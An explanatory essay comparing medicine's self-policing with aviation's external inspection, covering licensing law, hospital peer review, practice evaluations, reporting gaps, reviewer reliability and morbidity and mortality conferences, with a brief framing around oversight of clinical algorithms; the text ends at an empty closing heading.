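# Self-policing in medicine, external inspection in aviation, and the oversight of clinical algorithms

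## What does it mean to say that medicine polices itself?

Under medical self-regulation, doctors set the standards for medical work and judge whether other doctors have met them. In the United States, most of this judging happens inside hospitals. After a patient is harmed, a committee of the hospital's doctors may examine what a colleague did, a process called peer review. The department may also discuss the case at its morbidity and mortality conference, a regular meeting about deaths and complications. Writers on patient safety often contrast this with commercial aviation, where pilots must keep passing tests and outside investigators lead the inquiry after a crash.

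The contrast now applies to software as well as people. A clinical algorithm is software that predicts, diagnoses or recommends something in patient care. Some are simple, like the program in a hospital's ordering system that warns a doctor when a new prescription will react badly with a drug the patient already takes. Others make forecasts, like the model that warns the operating team when a patient's blood pressure is about to fall. Weiss and Richman, in *Professional Self-Regulation in Medicine*, point out that a peer review committee examines perhaps a few dozen bad outcomes a month, while order-checking software goes through thousands of entries a day. They ask whether such tools will eventually displace peer review. But somebody has to check the tools too, and much of that work is falling to the hospitals that use them, so it matters how well hospitals have checked their doctors.

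### From the state to the hospital

American law delegates authority over medical standards in stages. The federal government left medicine largely to the states, the states gave it to licensing boards led by physicians, and the boards defer to each hospital's medical staff, the organised body of doctors who hold privileges (permission to treat patients) there. The state also requires this arrangement. Weiss and Richman explain that a hospital must run a peer review process to treat patients and to receive money from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people.

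The legal basis for medical self-policing in the United States dates from 1889, when the Supreme Court upheld a West Virginia licensing law in *Dent v. West Virginia*. The law, passed in 1882, barred anyone from practising medicine without a certificate from the State Board of Health. A doctor could qualify with a diploma from a "reputable" medical college, ten years of continuous practice, or a pass in an examination. A practitioner named Dent had practised for only six years, and the board did not consider his Cincinnati college reputable. He carried on, and a court fined him fifty dollars. The justices reasoned that anyone may need a doctor but "comparatively few can judge" a doctor's learning and skill, so the public has to rely on a licence from an authority that can. The historian James Mohr, whose book on the case is the subject of Cascade's *Tell Me Mohr*, treats the ruling as the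 moment American law recognised medicine as a profession.

In the ruling, the U.S. Supreme Court did not limit the state to a single check at the start of a doctor's career, and it said expressly that advances in medicine might justify further conditions for staying in practice. Nor did it require doctors to run the licensing authority; they gained that role through politics. *Encroachment on the Medical Profession* (Shachar, Baruch and King, 2026) describes how physicians argued that their knowledge was too complex for laymen to regulate alone, and how the state boards, though government bodies, came largely under the direction of their physician members. Medical societies wrote the practice guidelines, which courts often adopted as the legal standard in malpractice cases. This arrangement is usually called a "social contract", in which doctors promise competence and service, and society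 leaves them considerable freedom in return.

In practice, even hospitals often had little authority over individual doctors. *Of Icebergs and Glaciers* (Ruger, 2012) traces this to court-made rules. Under the "locality rule", courts judged a doctor by the customs of the surrounding area, so two towns in one state could have different standards of acceptable care. Under the ban on the "corporate practice of medicine", courts stopped companies, and later hospitals, from controlling how doctors worked. Medicare, created in 1965, put large sums into this structure but did little to monitor what doctors did with the money. On Ruger's account, medicine grew "without meaningful public or private control through much of the twentieth century". If that is right, "self-policing" may be too generous a term for much of that period, since the profession had won freedom from outside control but had set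 up little policing of its own.

Doctors' freedom has shrunk lately. Shachar and colleagues document recent court rulings, statutes and executive actions on abortion, gender-affirming care and vaccines, which they regard as political intrusion on medical judgment. These measures govern which treatments a doctor may offer, but they don't fill this gap because they provide no information about whether a given surgeon's patients do well.

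### The argument that only doctors can judge doctors

*Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (Arrow, 1963) gives a fuller, economic version of the Supreme Court's 1889 reasoning. People learn which goods are worth buying by trying them or watching others try them. Severe illness is too infrequent for that, and recovery is unpredictable even under good treatment, so a patient can't infer much from a bad outcome about the quality of care. The doctor knows far more about what the treatment is likely to do. A patient may not know whether an operation worked, whereas a driver who couldn't build an engine still knows whether the car runs.

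Arrow argued that insurance could in principle solve the problem. If doctors' fees depended on how much patients benefited, patients would have no reason to worry about knowing less than their doctors. No such insurance exists, so other institutions take its place. The patient "replaces direct observation by generalized belief in the ability of the physician", the physician accepts a duty to act for the patient and not for profit, and the state restricts who may practise. In a footnote crediting the economist Reuben Kessel, Arrow conceded that licensing guarantees only that doctors were once trained, not that they continue to perform well as medicine changes.

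Arrow's point that buyers of care can't assess it themselves is a good argument for having experts judge it, but a much weaker one for having colleagues in the same hospital do so. A surgeon from another city who works for someone else could also judge it. Airline passengers can't assess a pilot's flying either, and aviation uses external inspectors.

Weiss and Richman give two further reasons for having a doctor's colleagues, rather than other experts, judge an error. Local doctors know the setting in which it happened, including the staff and the equipment. And people admit mistakes more readily among colleagues they trust, particularly when the law keeps what they say out of malpractice suits. Both reasons are plausible, but they are claims about how people behave, and evidence could overturn them. Weiss and Richman also give reasons for doubt. Committee members are unpaid, and the doctor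 whose career they may end can be a friend, a former classmate or a source of referrals. The first reason is also getting weaker, they add, because much of the information needed to judge care is now in electronic records and with colleagues who are not physicians.

### Codman's cards

Half a century before Arrow, the Boston surgeon Ernest Amory Codman gave a blunter answer. He accepted that a layman could not say why an operation had failed, but a layman could see that it had failed and insist that somebody find out why.

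Codman's "end result system" needed one card per patient. The card recorded the symptoms, the diagnosis that guided treatment, the treatment, any complications, the final diagnosis, and the patient's condition each year afterwards. In *A Study in Hospital Efficiency*, Codman (1918) gave the example of a man with a gangrenous appendix whose result a year after surgery was "perfect". Even a hospital trustee could approve that card, and could see from another that the hospital had not helped a patient who was no better a year after weeks of observation and an exploratory operation.

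Codman complained that the trustees had the hospital's money audited but took no inventory of what it bought. He gave several reasons why he thought nobody would change this. Few surgeons had results so much better than their colleagues' that they would welcome a comparison. The analysis would be tedious and create committee work. A superintendent who insisted on good results would lose the job. Patients assumed that somebody was already checking the results.

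In 1911 Codman opened a private hospital of about a dozen beds, and over the next five years he treated 337 patients there and published an abstract of every case. When a result fell short, he attributed it to the hospital's lack of skill, judgment, care or equipment, or diagnostic ability, to the patient's disease or refusal of treatment, or to a "calamity" that nobody knew how to prevent. Codman operated on 260 of the patients himself. Five of his patients died in the hospital, and he attributed all five deaths partly to errors of judgment. Another 25 operations that should have healed cleanly had minor wound complications. A better diagnosis might have spared about four patients exploratory surgery.

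Codman was unusually candid for a surgeon, but he judged his own results leniently. He called the technical failings he found "the weaknesses of modern surgery, not my weaknesses", and concluded that the hospital needed more patients rather than more skill. He may have been right, but nobody could check, and Codman knew it. He could offer only "my own word" for the figures, and he wrote that they would carry more weight if a hospital's trustees had audited them like financial accounts. He thought that publishing them at least discouraged him from cheating.

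In *The End Results of Health Care*, Donabedian (1989) describes how Codman resigned from Massachusetts General Hospital in 1914 to protest promotion by seniority, then immediately applied to be its surgeon-in-chief, arguing that his results were better than any other surgeon's. The next year, while chairing a meeting of the local medical society, he unveiled a cartoon of Boston's wealthy residents as an ostrich with its head in the sand, kicking golden eggs towards Harvard's doctors. He lost the chairmanship, his Harvard teaching post, friends and a good deal of income. The profession's resistance to being measured may not fully explain these losses, since Donabedian, who admired Codman, calls some of his conduct needlessly rash and provocative. By Codman's own account, Massachusetts General was soon keeping end-result cards itself.

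Codman chaired a surgeons' committee on the standardisation of hospitals, a forerunner of the Joint Commission, which now accredits most American hospitals. The morbidity and mortality conference also descends from his work. *Improving surgery* (Russell, 2013) traces it through a committee on anaesthesia deaths that Philadelphia's medical society set up in 1935. Such conferences have been compulsory in the training of American specialists since 1983. Much of Codman's original plan was lost. He wanted hospitals to follow every patient and publish the results, but at the conferences colleagues discuss only selected cases. Accreditors, in Donabedian's judgment, returned to measuring results only "after long years of unfortunate neglect". A review of the conferences by Chathampally, Cooper and colleagues still lists "lack of meaningful audit" among their inherited faults.

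### Five kinds of check and four tests

Arguments about medical oversight become confused when people use one word for licensing, accreditation and internal review. Licensing determines whether a person may practise medicine at all. Accreditation is an outside body's certification that an institution meets standards, mostly for organisation and process, such as having a procedure for reviewing deaths. Internal review is the examination of clinical work by the people or institution that did it. It includes peer review and morbidity and mortality conferences, even where the law requires them, because the reviewers are still insiders.

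External audit is the examination of actual performance, on a schedule or at random, by someone who does not answer to those being examined and has the power to require change. Outside involvement alone does not qualify. The British term "clinical audit" can mislead, because it covers any measurement of care against a standard, and clinicians often do the measuring themselves. Accident investigation starts from a particular disaster and tries to explain it. It can examine that event in great depth without revealing anything about routine performance.

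A hospital could therefore employ only licensed doctors, hold full accreditation, run a conference every week and investigate every unexpected death without any outsider ever having measured how well its surgeons operate. Four tests help to show whether this happens in practice.

1. Is the examiner independent? An examiner who depends on the examined for a salary, for referrals or for goodwill has a reason to be gentle.
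2. Is the check routine? If only a disaster sets it off, poor work that happens to end well stays invisible, and nobody learns how common the errors are among all the cases.
3. Does it look at actual work? A written policy on handwashing is not evidence that anyone washes their hands.
4. Can it compel change? An examiner who can only advise depends on the willingness of the people who have just had the bad news.

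Codman's reports do well on two of these tests, because he routinely covered every patient and he looked at real operations and their results. They plainly fail on independence, and the only thing compelling him to act was the embarrassment of publishing his own results. In a malpractice suit, the court is independent, examines the care the patient received and can order payment, but the check isn't routine, because it happens only after a patient is hurt and sues. Most real arrangements pass some of the tests in part. Passing all four doesn't prove that an audit makes care safer, which needs separate evidence.

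To say that medicine polices itself is to claim that clinical practice lacks the external audit that aviation has. Chathampally and colleagues write that the healthcare system "lacks real-time, third-party oversight" and so depends on voluntary reports and on searching records after the event. They mention this in passing, as background to advice on running better conferences, and offer no evidence for it. Licensing boards and accreditors exist, so the claim is false if it means that outsiders have no part in medicine. The narrower claim worth testing is that no independent examiner with the power to require changes routinely reviews the care doctors give. The claim about aviation equally needs testing, because aviation regulators let the companies they oversee carry out many of the checks themselves.

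## How does a hospital judge one of its own doctors?

Suppose a healthy fifty-year-old dies two days after a routine gallbladder operation at an American hospital. The hospital has to decide whether the surgeon was at fault and, if so, whether the surgeon should keep operating there. It does this through peer review. Weiss and Richman note that the process varies a good deal between hospitals, but most versions have similar stages.

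### From a death to a decision

The triggers for a review at HealthPartners, a health system in Minnesota, include unexpected death or disability, unmet standards of care, breaches of hospital policy, referrals from other committees, and requests from staff, patients or families. Typically a nurse in the quality department then screens the record and closes the case if it raises no question about a doctor's care. Injuries that nobody notices or reports never reach this screening.

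If the case survives screening, the committee assigns it to a peer. *Ongoing Professional Practice Evaluation* (University of Kansas Hospital, 2023) defines a peer as a practitioner with the same or similar knowledge and training in the specialty. So another surgeon reads the chart, may ask the operating surgeon for an account, and scores the care. A simple scale might have three levels: appropriate care, care that some surgeons would have provided differently, and care that most would consider unacceptable. The reviewer should judge each decision by what the surgeon knew at the time, which is hard for someone who knows that the patient died.

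The committee then discusses the case and agrees on a final score. At UCLA Health, the hospital system of the University of California, Los Angeles, the review committee gets its authority from the medical staff's executive committee, the doctors who oversee medical practice across the hospital. The review committee may dismiss the concern, send the surgeon a letter of advice or ask for closer monitoring. After a serious or repeated failing, it can recommend that the hospital restrict or withdraw the surgeon's privileges, and the executive committee decides whether to pursue the recommendation.

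A surgeon who faces losing privileges can ask for a hearing. The *Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986* describes a procedure that helps protect hospitals from lawsuits if they follow it. The hospital gives the surgeon its reasons and at least thirty days to request a hearing, then at least thirty days' notice of the date. The surgeon may bring a lawyer, cross-examine witnesses and present evidence, including evidence that a court would exclude. If waiting could put someone in imminent danger, the hospital can suspend the surgeon at once and hold the hearing afterwards.

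The hospital largely chooses who hears the case. It can agree on an arbitrator with the surgeon, or appoint a hearing officer or panel, provided nobody appointed competes directly with the surgeon for business. The Act doesn't exclude the surgeon's friends or business partners. The panel's written recommendation goes to the hospital's governing board, which makes the final decision and is usually the first body in the process that doctors don't control.

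Peer review meets two of the four criteria for an external audit, because it examines actual work and can compel change. It falls short on the other two because the reviewers are the doctor's colleagues and usually wait until something has gone wrong.

### Checks that don't wait for a death

Accreditation requires two further checks, and hospitals must carry them out even on doctors whom nobody suspects of anything.

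One way a hospital judges its doctors is ongoing professional practice evaluation (OPPE), in which it keeps collecting data on every doctor with privileges. Under the Joint Commission's published wording (2023), each department chooses its data, the medical staff approves the choice, and the hospital uses the results to decide whether to "continue, limit, or revoke" privileges. Under the *Medical Staff OPPE Policy* at HSHS, a Catholic hospital group in the Midwest, a worrying result goes to the department's chair, who then considers whether the doctor needs closer monitoring.

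The other check, focused professional practice evaluation, is a kind of probation for a particular procedure. The Joint Commission, in *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation (FPPE)*, requires it for every new privilege, because the hospital has no record of the doctor performing that procedure competently there. Vargas (2026), in *Joint Commission Update 2026*, a briefing by one of the accreditor's officials, rules out exemptions for board certification, experience or reputation, so even a celebrated surgeon arriving from another city must go through it. A hospital can also use focused evaluation when doubts arise about an established doctor. After the gallbladder death, for instance, a colleague might watch the surgeon's next ten operations. A hospital could put new software through a similar trial.

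The Joint Commission (2025) kept both requirements when it cut 48 percent of its detailed requirements for hospitals, effective January 2026. Ongoing evaluation is now standard MS.18.02.03 and focused evaluation is MS.18.02.01, but the commission told hospitals in *Accreditation 360* (2025) that its expectations of medical staffs had not changed.

Ongoing evaluation, unlike peer review, is supposed to be routine. In 2025, though, Joint Commission surveyors often found it missing or badly done. Vargas ranks the medical staff requirements that hospitals most often failed. Failure to follow the hospital's own bylaws or policies came first, and the next three all concerned ongoing evaluation. Some hospitals had no data on a doctor when they renewed that doctor's privileges. Others judged anaesthetists, psychiatrists and radiologists by the same generic figures, such as length of stay and whether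 the doctor had completed the records. Others relied on the department chief's opinion. These faults undermine the main purpose of ongoing evaluation. The ranking doesn't include the share of hospitals that had each one.

Even good data can mislead when a doctor treats few patients. If 2 percent of an average surgeon's patients die after a particular operation, that surgeon would expect one death in fifty operations. A surgeon with twice that death rate would still have about a 40 percent chance of recording one death or none, and so of looking no worse than average. A hospital may add figures from another hospital where the doctor has the same privileges, but must still collect its own.

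### The surgeon from Astoria

Doctors on review committees have long feared lawsuits from the colleagues they judge. The best-known of these suits, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in *Patrick v. Burget* (1988), came from Astoria, an Oregon town of about 10,000 people with one hospital.

Most of the hospital's doctors worked for a group practice, the Astoria Clinic. In 1973 a surgeon there, Timothy Patrick, turned down a partnership and started a competing practice. The clinic's doctors then referred almost none of their patients to him, preferring surgeons as far as fifty miles away. They often refused to cover for him and repeatedly criticised him for lacking cover.

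In 1979 a clinic partner complained to the hospital that Patrick had left a patient with a new associate, who then left the patient unattended. The hospital referred the matter to the state licensing board, where another clinic partner chaired the investigating committee and drafted a letter of reprimand. The board retracted the letter after Patrick went to court. Two years later, at the request of a clinic surgeon, the hospital reviewed Patrick's privileges, and its executive committee recommended ending them. The partner who had made the 1979 complaint chaired the hearing, and the panel's members refused to testify about their possible bias. Patrick resigned before they reached a decision.

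Patrick had already sued the clinic's doctors. The jury awarded him $650,000, which the trial court tripled to $1.95 million, as antitrust law requires. Weiss and Richman instead report a settlement of $2.2 million. The judge had instructed the jurors to find for Patrick only if the doctors had specifically intended to injure or destroy competition. An appeals court found substantial evidence of bad faith and called the doctors' conduct "shabby, unprincipled and unprofessional", but it overturned the award. It reasoned that the doctors shared the state's immunity from antitrust law because Oregon required and supervised peer review.

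On 16 May 1988 the Supreme Court reversed that ruling. Oregon required hospitals to review their doctors but left the merits of each decision to the hospitals. The state's health authority could make a hospital have a review procedure but had no power over the resulting decisions. When a doctor lost privileges, the licensing board received a report but could not reverse the decision. If the state's courts could hear such cases at all, they would ask only whether the procedure was reasonable and whether some evidence supported the result.

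Eighteen months before the Supreme Court ruled, Congress had responded to doctors' fear of such suits by passing the Health Care Quality Improvement Act in November 1986. The Act came too late to protect the Astoria doctors. It shields reviewers from damages on four conditions. They must reasonably believe that they are improving care, make a reasonable effort to find the facts, give the doctor a fair process, and reasonably believe that the facts justify their action. Courts presume that reviewers met all four unless the doctor proves otherwise. The Act doesn't shield reviewers from damages under civil rights law, and the government can still sue.

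Other laws keep the committee's records secret. Weiss and Richman explain that a patient who sues cannot obtain material produced for peer review, including a doctor's admission of error. The 1986 Act leaves the patient's right to sue intact, but the patient has to prove the case from other evidence. Secrecy may encourage candour, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether committees judge fairly and stops other hospitals from learning from their cases.

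### What hospitals must report

Congress also wanted to stop incompetent doctors from moving to another state and starting again with a clean record. Hospitals now have to report any action over competence or conduct that restricts a doctor's privileges for more than thirty days. They must also report a doctor who gives up privileges during an investigation, or in return for avoiding one. The reports go to the state medical board, which passes them to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a confidential federal file that hospitals and licensing boards can consult but patients can't. Every hospital has to check the file when a doctor applies and every two years after that.

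A hospital can avoid reporting a doctor by suspending them for exactly thirty days. It can also let the doctor resign during routine peer review, which HealthPartners describes as "not an investigation", though federal officials might disagree. Under the 1986 Act, an insurer faces a fine of up to $10,000 for each malpractice payment it fails to report, but the Act set no such fine for a hospital that hides a disciplinary action. The government can instead publish the hospital's name after an investigation, a warning and the chance of a hearing, and the hospital's reviewers then lose their immunity for three years.

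Hospitals seem to avoid reporting doctors. In *A case for revisiting peer review*, Hill, Martelli and Kuo (2018) cite research for California's legislature which found that organisations often press doctors to resign in ways that don't trigger a report. They also cite a federal inquiry which found that five veterans' medical centres had reported only one of nine disciplined doctors to the appropriate boards. One of the eight unreported doctors later lost privileges at another hospital for the same reason.

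Levine and Wolfe's *Hospitals Drop the Ball on Physician Oversight* (2009), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, found that nearly half of American hospitals had never reported a doctor to the Data Bank by the end of 2007, seventeen years after it opened. Some small hospitals may have had nobody to report. But in 1990 the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body, estimated that at any time 5 to 10 percent of doctors were incompetent, impaired or otherwise routinely working below standard. That estimate is rough, but even a rate several times lower would be hard to reconcile with so many hospitals reporting nobody.

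### Would another reviewer agree?

The verdict on the surgeon may also depend on which colleague reads the chart. Researchers test this by giving the same charts to two reviewers who work separately. Because two reviewers who rarely find fault will agree on most cases by chance, researchers measure their agreement with kappa, a statistic that corrects for this.

Suppose each reviewer reads 100 cases and flags 20 as poor care, and that they both flag the same 8.

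| | Second reviewer flags | Second reviewer passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer flags | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| First reviewer passes | 12 | 68 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 8 + 68 = 76 cases, or 76 percent, which sounds respectable. But if each had picked 20 cases at random, both would flag a given case 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and both would pass it 64 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8). Chance alone would give 68 percent agreement. Kappa divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that was possible:

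kappa = (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.08 / 0.32 = 0.25

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance. At a kappa of 0.25, the second reviewer would clear 60 percent of the cases the first reviewer flagged.

Real reviewers don't do much better. Goldman, in *The Reliability of Peer Assessments of Quality of Care* (1992), pooled earlier studies and concluded that doctors' agreement about quality was only slightly better than chance. Hayward and Hofer, in *Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors* (2001), had 14 trained internists make 383 reviews of 111 deaths at seven veterans' hospitals, judging whether better care could have prevented each one. Even the average of two reviewers' ratings had a reliability of only 0.34 on a similar scale from 0 to 1. These reviewers had training and a structured form, which many hospital committees lack.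 But they worked alone, while a committee can discuss a case before it settles on a score.

If reviewers disagree because each makes independent errors, more opinions should help. With a reliability of 0.25 for one reviewer, the standard formula for averaging ratings gives 0.8 for twelve. A hospital won't assign twelve surgeons to every chart, but it can more easily have a few surgeons read many of one doctor's charts, so that one harsh or lenient score counts for less.

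### Friends and competitors

Critics accuse peer review both of protecting bad doctors and of destroying good ones. Besides the missing reports, the best evidence of leniency comes from surveys of doctors. *Physicians' Perceptions, Preparedness for Reporting, and Experiences Related to Impaired and Incompetent Colleagues* (DesRoches, Rao and colleagues, 2010) reports a survey of American doctors in seven specialties, to which 1,891, or 64 percent, replied. Of those who replied, only 64 percent agreed that doctors should report every colleague who is significantly impaired or incompetent. Seventeen percent had direct knowledge of an incompetent colleague where they worked, and two-thirds of these said they had reported the most recent one. The most common reason for not reporting was believing that somebody else was dealing with it. The true rate of reporting may well be lower, since doctors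 were describing their own conduct and over a third did not reply.

The opposite complaint is "sham" peer review, in which doctors use the process to get rid of a competitor. Patrick persuaded a jury that this had happened to him, but nobody knows how common it is, partly because the records are secret. A disciplined doctor has a motive to call the review a sham, and the legal presumption in the reviewers' favour makes the charge hard to prove.

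Both problems arise when reviewers have a stake in the outcome, and protecting against one can worsen the other. Immunity makes it safer for reviewers to discipline a dangerous colleague, but also to ruin a rival. Keeping competitors off the hearing panel protects a doctor like Patrick, but in a small town the remaining surgeons may be the accused doctor's partners.

### The doctors in California's prisons

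The best argument for peer review comes from California's prison system, which had almost none. In 2005 the state admitted that a prisoner was dying needlessly every six or seven days because of poor medical care. One of the state's own expert witnesses said its prisons had hired any doctor with "a license, a pulse, and a pair of shoes". A federal judge put prison medical care under a receiver, who took over from the state in 2006.

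Hill and colleagues reconstructed what happened next from court papers, death reviews and prison records. From 2005 the prisons sent doctors without current board certification for testing at the University of California, San Diego. Of the first 53 tested, 18 passed, 32 passed with advice to retrain in some areas, and 3 failed. The prisons also set up a statewide peer review committee, which read up to 60 of a doctor's charts instead of relying on a single case. Between June 2005 and July 2007 the committee took action against 56 doctors, at a time when fewer than 300 of the system's medical posts were filled. Many other doctors left before the committee got to them.

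The death rate among prisoners then fell by 23 percent, from an average of 138.7 per 100,000 a year in 1998 to 2006 to 106.4 in 2007 to 2009. These figures are adjusted for age and exclude suicides, homicides and executions. A statistical analysis placed the turning point in 2007. Most of the receiver's other reforms, such as programmes for chronic illness, began in earnest only in 2008 and 2009, so Hill and colleagues credit the removal and replacement of bad doctors for the decline.

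The timing suggests that the later reforms were not the cause, and the death reviews make the explanation plausible. In 2006, prison doctors' errors contributed to six asthma deaths, and another prisoner died of pancreatitis after seeking care nine times in three days. Preventable deaths from heart disease and stroke halved between 2006 and 2009. Hill had led the receiver's other reforms and had openly criticised the pursuit of bad doctors, so the conclusion went against his earlier view. But he had also chaired the committee that oversaw peer review, so he was not a fully detached judge.

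The size of the fall is harder to explain. In a population of about 170,000, it amounts to roughly 55 fewer deaths a year. Reviewers judged only 66 deaths in 2006 to be preventable (18) or possibly preventable (48). Better doctors could account for the whole drop only if they prevented more than four-fifths of such deaths, or if the reviewers had missed many avoidable ones. The half-yearly death rate also fluctuated, and in the second half of 2009 it was almost the same as in the second half of 2004, before the purge was under way.

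Hill and colleagues had no comparison group, such as another state's prisons, so they could not rule out some other change in prisoners' health or care. They also could not separate the effect of peer review from the effects of changes that accompanied it. The receiver raised pay and hired better-qualified doctors, and the prisons replaced many nurses. Hill and colleagues say their results may not apply to ordinary hospitals, which start with far fewer dangerous doctors. The study makes it likely that removing very bad doctors saved some lives, but can't establish how many.

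The prison case is also weak evidence for leaving doctors to police themselves. When the prisons ran peer review on their own, the court's experts found it "bogus" or "not done at all". Peer review improved only after prisoners sued, a judge intervened and a university tested the doctors. Far more doctors left than lost their licences, so most of the problem doctors are probably treating patients somewhere else.

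## What do morbidity and mortality conferences and incident reports catch, and what do they miss?

After the gallbladder death, the surgeon may also have to explain the death at the surgery department's morbidity and mortality conference. The conference is meant to let the rest of the department learn from the death, and it can't take away anyone's privileges. Hospitals also collect incident reports, which are short accounts that staff file when something goes wrong. A hospital can't learn from either source about harm that nobody brings up, and researchers who compared them with patients' records found that most harm never reached them.

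### Choosing a case and following it up

*Systematic review of Morbidity and Mortality meeting standardisation* (Steel, Janda and colleagues, 2024) found that the most senior surgical trainee chooses the cases for the conference in some departments and an administrator does in others. That person may look for an error, an outcome that better care could have prevented, an unusually complex illness, or a case with something to teach. The review describes a survey of 129 surgery departments in the United States and Canada. Most had a designated person to run the conference, but fewer had written guidelines for choosing cases. Without guidelines, whoever chooses can easily pass over a common complication for a rarer and more interesting one.

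Conferences have no standard timetable. Some departments meet every week and others every three months, for anything from twenty minutes to four hours. Joseph, Garrubba and Melder (2017), in *Informing best practice for conducting morbidity and mortality reviews*, reproduce one agenda, which takes 75 minutes:

1. The leader reminds everyone that the discussion is confidential and that they should look for faults in the system (5 minutes).
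2. The team goes over progress on problems from earlier conferences (10 minutes).
3. Trainee doctors present the case as a timeline (10 minutes) and summarise the relevant research (5 minutes).
4. Everyone present tries to identify what led to the bad outcome (25 minutes).
5. The team sets up small groups to work on the main problems (10 minutes).
6. The leader repeats the reminder about confidentiality (5 minutes), and those attending evaluate the conference (5 minutes).

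Many conferences leave out the second and fifth steps. For *A descriptive study of morbidity and mortality conferences* (2007), Aboumatar, Blackledge and Dickson interviewed conference leaders in 12 departments at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore. Seven departments had a plan for assigning follow-up. In the other five, participants could agree that something had to change without assigning anyone to change it. Only one department used a structured method to look for underlying causes, and only five of the 12 leaders named patient safety or quality improvement as a goal.

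The audience at these conferences at Johns Hopkins was mostly doctors from the department concerned. Only one department had a standard way of getting the views of everyone who had cared for the patient, so a nurse who had watched the patient get worse might have no say. Some surgeons may be absent too. When Sinitsky, Gowda and colleagues (2019), in *Morbidity and mortality meetings to improve patient safety*, surveyed consultant surgeons in London, 72 of 104 said they attended all or almost all of these meetings. Only a third of the surgeons invited responded, and they may well have been the keener ones.

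Morbidity and mortality conferences often produce little in writing. Joseph and colleagues quote an earlier review which found that hospitals usually followed up by summarizing the case, naming someone to act, or both. Some also tracked each action and reported back at later meetings. Higginson, Walters and Fulop studied the meetings at an English hospital in 2012 and asked in their title whether such meetings were "an untapped resource" for governing patient safety. Joseph and colleagues cite that study as evidence that care improves when the meetings' conclusions reach the managers who run the wards.

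### Blaming the surgeon or the system

Conferences used to focus on the individual clinician. After the gallbladder death, colleagues would have asked whether the surgeon had cut the wrong duct or waited too long to operate again, and whether a more careful surgeon would have prevented the death. In the newer format, they would also ask why a scan took nine hours, or why the night nurse could not reach anyone senior.

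Russell, who chaired the surgery department at the University of New Mexico, says the surgeon is now a "crew member" rather than the "captain" of the ship. He thinks the change has rightly drawn attention to flaws in how hospitals organise care. Joseph and colleagues go further and recommend that conferences not focus on individuals at all, because people need to feel safe to discuss what went wrong.

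That recommendation has a drawback. Sometimes the main cause of a death is a doctor who shouldn't be treating patients, as some of the deaths in California's prisons suggest. If the people at a conference discuss only systems, they may never say so. The hospital then depends on peer reviewers to notice, and findings from one process may not reach the other.

In practice, many conferences mix the two approaches. For *Morbidity and Mortality Conference in Emergency Medicine Residencies*, Aaronson, Wittels and colleagues (2015) surveyed 188 directors of American emergency medicine training programmes, and 151 replied. Of these, 35 percent chose discussing bad outcomes as the main aim of their conference, 31 percent chose finding errors in the system and 17 percent chose finding errors in doctors' thinking. Steel and colleagues also describe a study of conferences that kept the doctors anonymous.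 Participants liked the anonymity, but it did not change whether the discussion centred on systems or individuals.

### Ten errors in 57 hours

Whatever the format, doctors have to be willing to call an error an error. For *Discussion of medical errors in morbidity and mortality conferences* (2003), Pierluissi, Fischer and colleagues sent trained physician observers to conferences at four American teaching hospitals between July 2000 and April 2001. The observers attended 332 case presentations, 100 in internal medicine and 232 in surgery.

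Internal medicine conferences averaged 34 minutes per case, and invited speakers took up 43 percent of the time. Surgical conferences averaged 12 minutes per case, had no invited speakers, and spent more than a third of the time on audience discussion.

An adverse event, meaning an injury from care, occurred in 37 percent of the internal medicine cases and 72 percent of the surgical cases. An error had caused the injury in 18 percent of the internal medicine cases and 42 percent of the surgical cases. The internists discussed these errors as errors about half the time, and the surgeons about three-quarters of the time. So in 100 internal medicine presentations, lasting about 57 hours in all, the observers heard colleagues discuss ten harmful errors as errors. In both specialties, the senior doctors leading the discussion seldom said explicitly that they were discussing an error or admitted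 one of their own.

The surgeons did much better, which suggests that the problem was partly custom and that other departments could change. UCSF (2003), the San Francisco university where some of the researchers worked, quoted the response that if the researchers returned, they would find that many of the changes they favoured had "already been instituted". That may have been true of the four hospitals, but the interviews at Johns Hopkins a few years later suggest that the changes had not spread everywhere.

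### The deaths that never reached the conference

Pierluissi and colleagues could observe only the cases that departments chose to present. To learn what departments left out, researchers need a separate list of complications. Many American hospitals have one for surgery because they take part in the American College of Surgeons' registry, the National Surgical Quality Improvement Program. A trained reviewer goes through a sample of operations and records deaths and complications, whether or not the surgeon has mentioned them.

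Hutter, Rowell and colleagues (2006) compared the registry with the conference in one hospital's general surgery division over a year, in *Identification of Surgical Complications and Deaths*. At the conference, where surgeons and trainees reported their own cases, the division recorded 53 deaths among 5,905 patients, or 0.9 percent. The registry's nurse reviewer examined 1,439 of the operations and found 28 deaths, or 1.9 percent. At that rate, the whole division would have had about 115 deaths. The complication rate was 6.4 percent at the conference and 28.9 percent in the registry.

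The sampled operations might have been riskier than the rest, which would exaggerate the difference between the two rates. But The Hospitalist's report on Hutter's presentation of the results to a surgeons' congress gives a comparison that avoids this problem. The weekly conferences had noted only 14 of the 28 deaths that the nurse found.

Miller, Filson and colleagues (2006), in *Comparing performance of Morbidity and Mortality Conference and National Surgical Quality Improvement*, did the same for urology at the University of Michigan. The registry found 347 complications in its sample of operations from 2004, and the surgeons had reported 47 of them (14 percent) to the conference. The odds of reporting a circulatory complication were about eleven times the odds of reporting a urinary one, although the small numbers make that ratio very uncertain. The difference may arise because urologists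 see urinary complications so often that they no longer find them worth discussing.

Departments may not realise how much they miss. The *National survey of surgical morbidity and mortality conferences* (2006) drew 546 replies from 34 institutions. Reportedly, 74 percent of surgery departments discussed every death and 50 percent discussed every complication. Some may have done so, but a department that relies on surgeons to bring their own cases could miss half its deaths and still sincerely report that it discusses them all.

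Errors that happen to do no harm are even less likely to reach the conference. Bernstein (2016), an orthopaedic surgeon, gives the example of a surgeon who fails to prescribe treatment to prevent blood clots after an operation. The mistake won't come up at the conference until a patient develops a clot, and the surgeon may repeat it many times before then. People in aviation try to learn of such mistakes earlier, partly through confidential reports from crews.

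### Why hospitals keep holding them

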